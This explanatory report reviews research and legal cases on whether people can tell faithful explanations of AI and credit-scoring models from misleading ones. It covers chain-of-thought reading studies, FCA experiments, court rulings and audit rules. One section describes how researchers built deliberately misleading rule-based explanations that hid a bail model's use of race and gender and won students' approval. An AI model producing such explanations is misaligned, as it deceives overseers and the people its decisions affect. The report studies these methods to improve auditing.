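An auditor who wants to learn from a chain of thought why a model decided something has to work out which parts of the text led to which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can do this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They gave 80 university graduates 50 multiple-choice questions about reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written while solving school arithmetic problems. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences. Participants had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would make the model write a different target sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

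### Which sentence led to which

To establish the right answers, Levy and colleagues deleted one earlier sentence, left the rest of the reasoning in place, and had the model write the target sentence again. They used settings that make a model produce the same output every time it receives the same text, so only the deletion could explain a change. Another language model then rated the similarity of the new and old sentences out of 10. The researchers counted the deleted sentence as mattering if the rating was 2 or lower and as not mattering if it was 8 or higher, and left out the cases in between. They checked a sample of 200 sentences by hand and agreed with the rating model on all of them. Each question offered one sentence that mattered and three that didn't.

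In one question, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When the download is 40% complete, Windows restarts to install updates, which takes 20 minutes, and she then has to begin the download again. In the target sentence, Qwen3 wonders whether beginning again means that Carla loses all her progress. In the four earlier sentences, the model:

- says it will try to work out how long the download takes;
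- repeats that the restart comes 40% of the way through and that Carla must begin again;
- says it needs the total time, including the interruption;
- says it will first break the problem into parts.

At least half of the participants chose the second sentence, but the right answer was the fourth. Without the fourth sentence, the model replaced its question about Carla's progress with a statement that it would break the problem down step by step.

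This example also shows how narrow the test is. The model could do without the second sentence because the same facts were still in the question. When the researchers deleted the fourth, the model wrote a similar sentence in its place, and it might have asked about Carla's progress soon afterwards. A sentence therefore counts as a cause only if nothing else in the text would have the same effect at that point. If two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, just as overlapping inputs can both look irrelevant in a deletion test on a credit model. The test also measures only the effect on the next sentence, whereas an auditor wants to know what decided the loan. Someone who chose the second sentence had arguably understood what the model's question was about.

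The participants did badly even though the instructions defined the task exactly, the opening of the replacement sentence gave them a strong hint, and high scorers earned a bonus. They spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and taking longer didn't make them more accurate. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen3's. The Qwen3 score is worse than guessing, which suggests that they shared a mistaken idea of how the text worked.

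Agreement between readers was also an unreliable sign that an answer was correct. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right only 40% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 42%). A team of auditors who voted on such questions would do better than its average member but would still get most of them wrong.

People with a master's degree scored 29% and those with only a bachelor's degree 28%. Neither familiarity with reasoning text nor frequent use of AI tools made a significant difference. Levy and colleagues didn't compare specialists with anyone else, so these results don't show that training in machine learning is useless. Guessing on 50 questions would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points between people, and the actual figure was 8.6. Luck therefore explains a good part of the differences, and the study could have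 missed a modest benefit from education.

### Spotting wrong credit decisions

Explanations of credit decisions are usually much shorter than a chain of thought. Researchers at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders, and the University of Warwick tested several short formats (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025, *Credit where credit is due*). They showed 8,860 adults five credit card applications each. Participants imagined that they were the applicant, compared the applicant's profile with a message from the lender, and accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

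One acceptance and one refusal were correct. The other three decisions were wrong refusals, each with a different cause:

- The algorithm used wrong data, recording a debt collection account that didn't appear in the applicant's profile.
- The algorithm relied too much on one input. It refused someone who earned £180,000 and was using 11% of their credit limit, solely because of one debt collection account.
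- The algorithm ignored a relevant input. It refused someone without considering their income of £280,000.

Participants could check the first error against the profile, but had to use their own judgement for the other two. In those cases, "wrong" meant that the decision didn't match the researchers' prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. Some participants may have had good reasons to disagree; for example, the applicant with the £280,000 income had a late payment and was using 80% of their credit limit.

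The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants, but didn't indicate which items the algorithm had used. The second listed only the inputs it had used, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt the applicant. The third combined features of both. The fourth added the exact rule to the third. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) shows that in two of the wrong refusals, the rule was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts in the last 24 months. The table gives the share of participants who judged each decision correctly.

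| Decision | All available data | Inputs considered | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong refusal: wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Wrong refusal: relied too much on one input | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Wrong refusal: ignored a relevant input | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Average | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

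More detail about the algorithm made no significant difference when the decision was correct. Two of the three more detailed formats helped slightly when the data was wrong. But all three made people much less likely to challenge a refusal when the algorithm's logic was at fault, and showing the exact rule reduced challenges the most. The averages depend on the researchers' choice to make three out of five decisions wrong. If wrong decisions were rarer, the averages would be closer together, but people who received a wrong decision would be no better at noticing it.

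Between 74% and 78% of participants who saw the more detailed explanations said they had enough information, compared with 62% of those who saw only the list of data. They were also more likely to feel confident about challenging a decision (76% to 78%, compared with 72%). The survey asked how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong, so the answers may reflect willingness to object more than belief in their own judgement. A lender that chose its format by asking customers which they liked would have rejected the one that worked best on average.

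Some people who challenged a wrong refusal did so for the wrong reason. Among those who challenged the refusal that ignored income, 61% of people given the list of data picked the right error from a menu, compared with 41% to 45% in the other groups. Multiplying these figures by the share of each group that challenged the decision gives about 31% who both challenged it and picked the right error with the list of data, compared with 14% to 16% in the other groups. For the refusal based on wrong data, the same calculation gives 63% with the list of data and 73% to 75% with the other formats.

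Belton and colleagues suggest two explanations for their results, though they didn't design the experiment to test either. A mistake in the data may be easier to see when there are fewer items to read. And people who see how an algorithm decides may check whether it followed its own logic without asking whether the logic makes sense. The second is a particular risk for auditors, because comparing a decision with a written rule feels like a complete check.

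This experiment tested whether readers spot wrong decisions rather than unfaithful explanations. The explanations accurately described what the algorithm did. Even when the data was wrong, they gave the figure that the algorithm had used. People who challenged the refusal of the £280,000 earner were objecting to a bad rule that had been accurately explained.

The result for wrong data is more directly useful. More than nine in ten adults challenged the decision when the explanation contradicted a record in front of them. But an explanation can misdescribe the model and still agree with everything in the applicant's file.

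### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

Showing readers the whole model could give them information that short explanations leave out. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that did this, with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted inputs. Some used a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others used one with eight. Within each group, some saw the formula and others saw only the predictions. The two models made the same predictions for nearly all of the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

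In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. If the model predicts m, a participant guesses u that it will, and the participant's own estimate is a, then

prediction gap = |m − u| and deviation = |m − a|.

A small prediction gap means the participant understands how the model behaves. Deviation measures how far the participant's own estimate is from the model's advice. For example, if a participant guesses that the model will predict $1 million, the model predicts $1.2 million, and the participant then estimates the price at $1.1 million, the prediction gap is $200,000 and the deviation is $100,000.

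People who saw the two-input formula had the smallest prediction gaps. This is good evidence that a faithful explanation can help people without technical training predict a model's behaviour, if the model is simple enough. People who saw the eight-input formula had the largest gaps, larger even than people who saw no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the amount of detail overwhelmed them.

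Understanding the model didn't help people catch its mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this overestimate than those who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula made worse estimates than people who saw only the predictions, and people with no model did best. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had similar results.

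The last two experiments suggest a partial remedy. When participants estimated every price before learning anything about the model, those who later saw its formula were better at correcting its mistakes than participants who saw the formula in the first two experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. An auditor could easily apply the first idea by writing down what should matter in a case before opening the explanation. This should help the auditor catch unreasonable decisions, but it helps less with checking faithfulness, because the auditor's expectations are about lending, not the model.

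Being able to predict a model's output from an explanation helps a reader audit the explanation more than understanding it does, because the reader can then carry out a counterfactual test on a new case. Participants in these experiments saw the model's output after every guess. Someone who has only a refusal letter gets no such feedback, and can understand a false explanation as well as a true one.

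### An explanation designed to mislead

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed readers deliberately inaccurate explanations of a model. The readers were 47 law students who knew at least something about bail, the decision whether a defendant can go home before trial. The researchers first asked them which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use and which it should leave out. The students most often wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

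The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, against the students' wishes, and ignored both kinds of history they wanted it to use. The model was a set of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to some students and see whether they objected. They also generated three explanations, each another set of if-then rules that closely matched the model's decisions. To make the most misleading one, their software searched for accurate rules that included the facts the students liked and left out race and gender. This was possible because other facts about the defendants carried much of the same information as race and gender.

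In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the preferred history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the preferred history, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

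Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is too large to be chance. The students were misled even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The fidelity figures couldn't have helped them either, because the explanation that showed the use of race scored almost the same as the two that left it out. Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way.

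The students rejected the model when they saw race and gender in the explanation, accepted it when they didn't, and gave reasons consistent with this, so they weren't reading carelessly. The most misleading explanation was a complete set of rules that a court could have used as a model. An honest explanation of such a model would have looked exactly the same, so readers could not have told the two apart by reading better, however much they knew about law or machine learning.

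Anyone with the defendants' records could find part of the problem by applying the misleading rules to them and counting the results by race. This would show nearly the whole gap, because an explanation that matches 98.2% of a model's decisions can understate the gap between two groups of equal size by at most 3.6 percentage points. That limit follows from Balagopalan and colleagues' theorem. But the rules use factors such as home ownership and time in jail, and a reader can't tell from the rules alone how these differ by race.

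Asking questions also seemed to help. The researchers let the six remaining students explore the model with a tool that could, for instance, explain its decisions separately for defendants of different races. Only one would have deployed the model. Six people are too few to establish much, and the tool's answers were truthful, which an auditor can't assume when the provider controls them. The result still suggests that the students could recognise discrimination but were held back by having only a single page to rely on.

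### Data scientists with scrambled charts

Specialists have an obvious advantage with attribution charts, which they use in their work. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 people who worked in machine learning at a large technology company. Each explored a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. They used either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each input and is therefore easier to display. The researchers had prepared six issues for them to find. In one, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, a common way of filling in missing values, which produced a strange spike in the charts.

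On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues, though they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four of the 11 found the problem with age. One participant wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the input names rearranged, so that the inputs with the least influence appeared to have the most. This survey comes closer than the other studies to testing whether specialists notice an unfaithful explanation.

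Those who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less confident that the explanations were. They seem to have noticed that something was odd and blamed the model, although only the labels had changed. Few people in any group explicitly voiced suspicion of the model, the data or the tool. The scrambled charts didn't significantly change how ready people thought the model was for use, and about two-thirds of all participants rated it as ready. One participant with a scrambled chart explained why it was sensible that a college education, a full-time job and marriage indicated a high income. Stories like this make an explanation plausible, and anyone can supply one for almost any list of inputs.

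Only 5.6% of these specialists could accurately describe what the scores meant in an explanation of a single prediction, and more than half didn't understand the scores at all. The specialists made fewer mistakes with the GAM than with SHAP, so the choice of format matters for them too.

In a later experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 machine-learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. The control group used ordinary code and had no explanation tools. People who received charts from SHAP or a GAM spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools, which the researchers had expected to encourage more careful thinking, didn't solve the problem.

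The researchers attribute this to people settling for an answer that seems good enough. In their example, a model predicts that a 37-year-old first-class passenger survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, and the question is which change would reverse the prediction. Raising the passenger's age to 70 would not, because first-class travel outweighs age for this passenger, but it sounds right because older passengers were less likely to survive. A chart that shows the general effect of age makes this wrong answer more tempting. A practitioner who changes the age and runs the model again sees immediately that the prediction stays the same.

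### Where training helps

None of these experiments gave specialists and non-specialists the same task, so any comparison between the two groups is indirect. The best evidence that training helps is the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues. Participants for whom machine learning was a larger part of their daily work, and those who had used it for longer, read values and rankings off the charts more accurately. Those who had used it for longer were also more reluctant to deploy the model.

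Experience had a much weaker relationship with scepticism. It had a correlation of −0.17 with confidence in the explanations and −0.27 with confidence in the model. The researchers call these relationships strong, but experience accounts for only about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence, respectively. One participant with four years of experience saw a scrambled chart and reported no warning signs. In the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, prior experience didn't stop people from settling for plausible but wrong answers. Accurate answers tended to come from people who were less confident and more sceptical. Both findings are exploratory (the researchers looked for these patterns after collecting the data), so they deserve less weight than the main results.

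Specialists may also use explanations for different purposes. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 expert and novice data scientists and found that curiosity drove the novices, while efficiency and caution drove the experts. Caution is useful to an auditor if it leads to further checks, but a focus on efficiency could lead an expert to accept the first chart that looks normal.

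Knowledge of the subject also matters, but it can make people easier to fool. The law students knew which facts a bail decision shouldn't depend on and applied that knowledge consistently, so it was easy to predict what would satisfy them. A company can predict its auditor's objections without a survey, because laws against discrimination list the forbidden characteristics. Someone with no opinion about bail might have been harder to fool in this way, though probably no better at judging the model.

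Training therefore helps most with understanding an explanation, for example which direction a bar points or what a score measures. It helps much less with judging whether the explanation is true of the model, because the page usually lacks the evidence. A machine-learning specialist's main advantage is being able to get that evidence, by running the model on changed inputs or comparing its decisions with the stated rule, and most of this advantage is lost when the specialist has only the page. Non-specialists can gain some of it from a second source, as the FCA's participants did when they compared the algorithm's data with the applicant's profile.

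None of these experiments recruited a group of practising auditors. Auditors might do better than members of the public, since they are accountable for their conclusions, can spend hours on a file, and may assume that a company wants to look good. They might also do worse, since they have many files to review and, unlike most of the FCA's participants, may see no record that contradicts the explanation. A direct test would give auditors faithful and unfaithful explanations of the same decisions and ask them to tell the two apart, first by reading alone and then with permission to submit changed cases to the model. The difference between the two scores would measure how much of the problem comes from the auditors' training and how much from what they are allowed to see.

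## Cases in which courts and regulators checked an explanation

Judges and officials sometimes have to decide whether a company's explanation is true, usually with no training in machine learning. The best-documented example is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. It began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her not creditworthy. But the information D&B gave CK about her assessment, including a score, showed her credit standing was very good.

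### An explanation that the refusal contradicted

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to disclose any more. It had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" in the score. In October 2019, the court found that this explanation didn't let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score.

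The ruling became final, but D&B supplied nothing further. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city declined because it considered the information D&B had already provided sufficient. The judgment doesn't describe what the city's officials checked. Without technical knowledge, they could have compared CK's very good score with the refusal CK had received, or seen that D&B had added nothing since a court found its information inadequate.

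CK challenged the city's decision in the Administrative Court of Vienna, which did notice the contradiction. That court had to specify what D&B must disclose, and it appointed an expert to work this out. The expert listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data that D&B had used to produce each factor in the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
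- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age range that always earns the same number of points.

The expert also wanted D&B to supply a list of other people's scores, calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could verify the rest of the information. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the Advocate General's opinion advising the Court before its ruling, adds that the list had to cover at least 25 comparable cases and that these could not be anonymised.

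The first four items would let CK recalculate her own score. If the formula gives her 12 points for her age, 5 for her address and so on, anyone with a calculator can check whether the total matches the score on file. But a company could invent a formula that produces the right total for her and nobody else, much as Le Merrer and Trédan's bouncer can invent a dress code that excludes one guest. To escape detection, an invented formula would also have to produce the right scores for the other 25 people on the list. If it gives the wrong score to one person in ten, the chance that it gets all 25 right is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. If it is wrong for only one person in fifty, the chance is about 60%, so the list would usually not expose it.

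These figures assume that somebody picks the 25 cases at random. The expert expected D&B to draw up the list, and a dishonest company could choose cases that match its explanation. A court could prevent this by choosing the cases itself from a full log. The check would then suit non-specialists, because it takes arithmetic rather than an understanding of machine learning. A formula with a thousand inputs would be too long to work through by hand, but a technician could run the same comparison with software.

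### What the Court of Justice required

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can determine whether it is accurate. The Vienna court reasoned that the right would otherwise be useless, because companies could provide incorrect information.

Richard de la Tour largely agreed. He didn't think companies had to disclose algorithms, which he considered too complex for people without technical expertise. But he thought the information they provided must be complete enough for the recipient to verify its accuracy and check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result.

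The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person in CK's position is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. A company must give this explanation even if its system is complex.

The words "actually applied" bring the GDPR close to requiring explanations to be faithful, though its text doesn't state this. They also mean that D&B has to explain any difference between the profile behind the refusal and the result that CK received.

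However, the Court's answer has no equivalent of the Advocate General's verification test. CK has a right to a true explanation, but the Court didn't say how she could check that it is true. The Court discussed verification only for the personal data used in the assessment, which people can check under another part of the same article. CK could therefore confirm that D&B had her correct address without learning whether the address affected her score.

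The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If D&B told CK that she would have passed if she had lived in another district, she would easily understand this, but she couldn't test it without submitting the changed address to D&B's system.

An explanation that the customer can understand is therefore not enough to verify accuracy. Many customers would struggle to follow the expert's list, but it would expose many false accounts. A company could supply both. Richard de la Tour expressly allowed companies to volunteer technical details, as long as they also give an understandable explanation.

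If customers can't verify the explanation, authorities and courts have to do it. A company that claims its information contains trade secrets or other people's data must hand that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. The ruling also disallowed an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret.

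The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority or court could use the confidential material to check independently whether the company's explanation was accurate. The Court's answer covers only the use of that material to weigh secrecy against access. It does not prevent an authority from checking accuracy as well, and data protection authorities can demand whatever information they need for their work. But an official could study D&B's formula, decide that it was a genuine trade secret, and never test whether it produced CK's score.

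### Explaining a score that the lender never saw

D&B's explanation may have been accurate but described the wrong assessment. The Court considered whether D&B had prepared a profile for the phone operator that it never gave to CK. In that case, the remedy would be to give CK access to the operator's version.

A German judgment, *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), describes how an agency can produce several scores for one person. In July 2022, the agency told three banks that the plaintiff was a "very critical risk" and put the plaintiff's probability of meeting their obligations at 1.93% or 3.92%. When people ask about themselves, the agency calculates a separate "base score", which for the plaintiff was 9.91% as of April 2023. Some of the difference may be due to the gap of just over eight months between the dates, but even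 a perfectly faithful explanation of the 9.91% would explain a figure that the banks hadn't used.

None of the faithfulness tests in the earlier experiments would detect this, because they all compare an explanation with the model output it is meant to explain. A clerk could detect it by asking the bank which score it received and when.

### Later cases in Austria and Germany

The Court of Justice left the Vienna court to decide exactly what D&B must disclose, and that court does not appear to have published a decision since. Other courts have applied the ruling. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, an article on a trade news site, describes a separate judgment by the Federal Administrative Court on 28 May 2025. A credit agency had told the complainant that it made no automated decisions and had no specific scores for them. The proceedings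 revealed that the agency had sent scores to companies in 2016 and 2018, including a score of 2.02, which meant very good creditworthiness.

The agency also relied on trade secrecy. The court repeatedly asked it to submit the supposed secrets for assessment, as the Court of Justice requires, but the agency never did. The court ordered the agency to provide a proper explanation within four weeks. The procedure for disputed secrets evidently depends on companies cooperating, or on courts being willing to rule against them when they don't.

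*Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz notizen, summarises two further regulatory decisions from September 2025. In the first, a consumer applied online to an Austrian energy supplier, which confirmed the contract and then rejected it about a minute later, having used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that no human had taken part in the rejection. Its decision (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) found that KSV1870 had made an unlawful automated decision and had failed to give the consumer meaningful, understandable information about the logic involved. According to noyb, the privacy group that represented the consumer, the authority ordered KSV1870 to explain the score and banned it from using the consumer's data for automated credit checks.

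In the second case, the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000. The company had rejected credit card applications automatically and replied with boilerplate when customers asked why. An official can recognise boilerplate by reading a few letters side by side. Letters giving each customer a specific but invented reason would have looked much better.

German courts have also ordered more detailed explanations. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* mentions that a Wiesbaden court required SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, to explain the individual factors behind a customer's score of 85.96%. A list of individual factors gives an auditor more to test than a general description, but only if the auditor has the means to test it.

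Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has limited who can demand an explanation. Its judgment of 11 June 2026 concerned a person whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. Such companies use scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score can lead to automatic refusal. The lower court had thought it sufficient that scores generally play a decisive part in these decisions. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set aside the lower court's judgment because that court had not established that any particular automated decision had affected this person. The German court took a similar view in the judgment on the three banks, where it found that a mere possibility of influence was not enough.

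This limit makes false explanations harder to discover. In the KSV1870 case, the consumer received a rejection within about a minute and had good reason to suspect the score. A customer who never sees the option to pay by invoice may not realise that anyone made a decision. The evidence is in the shop's records, and the customer may need it before the credit agency has to explain anything.

On the same day, according to PPC Land, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof also held that general economic statistics used to calculate a score are not personal data about the customer, so people can't demand them under the general right to see their own data. The court left open whether agencies must disclose them when explaining the logic of a decision. If they don't have to, a customer might receive their own data and score but not the figures that connect the two, and so couldn't redo the calculation as the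 Vienna expert intended.

### What American examiners asked lenders

European cases usually start with a complaint from one person. American financial supervisors can instead examine directly how a lender produces its refusal letters. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes such examinations at car lenders. Some of their credit-scoring models used more than a thousand input variables.

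The examiners reviewed how the lenders chose the reasons in their adverse-action notices when a refusal was based on a model's score. They found that the lenders hadn't done enough to ensure the notices complied with the law, and hadn't validated that their process for choosing reasons gave accurate results. They directed the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders updated their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing at the time of publication.

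The CFPB found that the lenders had no adequate evidence that the reasons in their letters were true, though it did not report that any of the reasons were false. Lacking that evidence is still a serious failing. In Blattner and Spiess's tests on models with 652 inputs, the reasons LIME chose were barely better than random ones. A lender that adopted such a method without testing it could send out thousands of misleading letters, each of which would look like an ordinary list of reasons.

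A non-specialist could have made the examiners' basic finding by asking the lender for its validation report and learning that there wasn't one. Judging whether a report is any good takes more skill, but the CFPB's teams included data scientists, who analysed lenders' data and tested their models. At credit card companies, examiners used open-source software to build alternatives to the lenders' models. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce racial disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. The City of Vienna, by comparison, had only D&B's statements and the documents in the case.

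The CFPB's account doesn't show how widespread the problem was. To protect the lenders' anonymity, the agency refers to institutions in the plural even when a finding concerns only one, so "auto lenders" may mean a single company.

It is unclear whether examiners still do this work. The January report relied on Circular 2022-03 for the point that lenders must be able to validate their explanation methods, and the CFPB withdrew that circular four months later. Regulation B still requires lenders to give accurate reasons, so a lender that can't validate its method still risks breaking the law. But an examiner who asks for validation can no longer cite current guidance that calls for it, and would have to argue that the duty to give accurate reasons implies a duty to check them.

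### How the failures came to light

In all these cases, a person without technical training could recognise the evidence of failure. CK was refused despite a very good score. The agency in the May 2025 case said it had no scores, although it had sent some to its clients. KSV1870's score led to a rejection in about a minute, the Hamburg company sent boilerplate, and the American car lenders had not validated their methods. Exposing the failure usually depended on a second source, such as the decision itself or the agency's dealings with its clients. This matches the FCA's experiment, in which most people noticed an error when the explanation contradicted a record in front of them.

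No court or regulator in these cases identified a specific false explanation that agreed with the decision and everything else on file. Explanations of this kind misled Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students. Companies may rarely give such explanations, or they may give them without anyone catching them, and we can't tell which from these cases.

Another reason cases are a poor guide to how often explanations are false is that so few false ones could ever reach a court. If companies sent out 1,000 false explanations, one in twenty contradicted something the recipient could see, and one in ten of those recipients pursued a complaint, there would be five complaints. The real proportions are unknown, but pursuing a complaint can take years. CK won her first court ruling in 2019 and was still waiting for a proper explanation in 2025. The complainant in the May 2025 case had complained in December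 2018. The cases are not evidence that most explanations are false either, because people have little reason to sue over accurate ones.

Larger collections of records could reveal contradictions that no single customer would see, such as two people with nearly identical data and very different scores. According to datenschutz notizen, noyb coordinated requests by 2,440 people for their data from the credit agency CRIF, and evaluated more than 40,000 records of companies' queries, with over 28,000 scores. This is the sort of pooling Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg had in mind. But people who join a campaign against a credit agency may have worse experiences than its other customers, so the share of bad explanations among them would not be a reliable estimate for all customers.

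Official complaint figures also don't show how common false explanations are. In September 2025, Austria's social affairs minister told parliament that the ministry received only very occasional complaints about entries in credit databases and had no information on the economic effects of faulty or opaque credit ratings (Schumann, 2025). Someone who receives a false but believable explanation has no reason to complain, so the ministry would receive few complaints whether such explanations were rare or common.

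## Who audits AI systems and what they are trained to check

Routine checks could catch false explanations that never lead to a complaint. For most high-risk systems in Europe, the company that built the system does the first check.

### Providers that assess themselves

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight groups. Groups 2 to 8 include education, hiring, credit and public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems in these groups assess them by "internal control", with no outside body. Group 1 covers biometric systems, such as face recognition. Their providers need an independent assessor, known as a notified body, unless they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications, in which case they may also use internal control.

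Under internal control, as set out in *Annex VI* (the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text), the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It also examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. The Act requires that users can interpret the output, so the provider has to consider explanations. But it could complete every step without changing an applicant's job history and rerunning the model, although its engineers have the model and could easily do so.

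Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that an audit's value depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods. When a product team checks its own product, Diakopoulos prefers to call it an evaluation or an assurance exercise rather than an audit. Such a team has the best possible access but little independence.

The Digital Omnibus didn't change this. It replaced one paragraph of Article 43, on AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and left Annex VI unchanged. The Commission may later require outside assessment for groups 2 to 8, taking into account how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Judging how well internal control works would take some independent testing.

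### Authorities that inspect later

National authorities can inspect a system once it is on the market. For a bank or insurer, the authority is normally its existing financial supervisor, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 74*. The article, which the Omnibus left unchanged, covers access to documentation, data and source code, but doesn't expressly mention testing the model with invented applicants. General EU product rules let authorities obtain and examine products, which probably includes testing software this way, but a caseworker would have to think of doing so.

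The law expects these authorities to have specialists. *Article 70*, as published on the European Commission's website with the 2026 amendments, requires enough permanent staff with "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies" and knowledge of data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Member states must review the need for staff and skills every year. An authority could meet this requirement with a small technical team, even if the caseworker who reads a particular file has no such training.

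*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule in setting up these authorities a week before the August 2025 deadline. The European Commission also reported delays in designating authorities and assessment bodies when it proposed the Omnibus later that year. Member states have had more than a year since then, and the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, so these findings are a poor guide to how prepared the authorities will be.

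The Omnibus gave some of the supervision to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Office will supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a hiring tool from a company that sells its own language model. It generally won't supervise systems that banks provide. The Office can order a company to give access to its system and explain it, and can appoint independent outside experts and auditors. These powers matter because testing chains of thought takes skills that few national caseworkers are likely to have.

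Companies that use AI have a much weaker duty to train people. The amended Article 4 requires them to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A compliance officer who reviews explanations may therefore know very little about how methods such as SHAP work.

### Model validators in banks

Large banks have long separated the people who build a model from those who check it. American regulators issued guidance on this in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other agencies. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with assets above $30 billion. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing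 in the bank to get the model changed.

In theory, these validators are best placed to test an explanation, but they mostly check whether the model predicts well. If a model gives 1,000 borrowers a 5% risk of default, for example, validators check whether about 50 of them default. A model could pass this test while every refusal letter named the wrong reasons, because the letters have no effect on who defaults. The guidance mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess whether a model's design is sound, but someone would still have to check the explanations those measures produce.

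The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A misleading letter therefore matters mainly if it could cost the bank money, for instance through a breach of Regulation B.

Supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, though they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that screens loan applications. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about such models. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on how examiners should review credit-scoring models, which predated SHAP.

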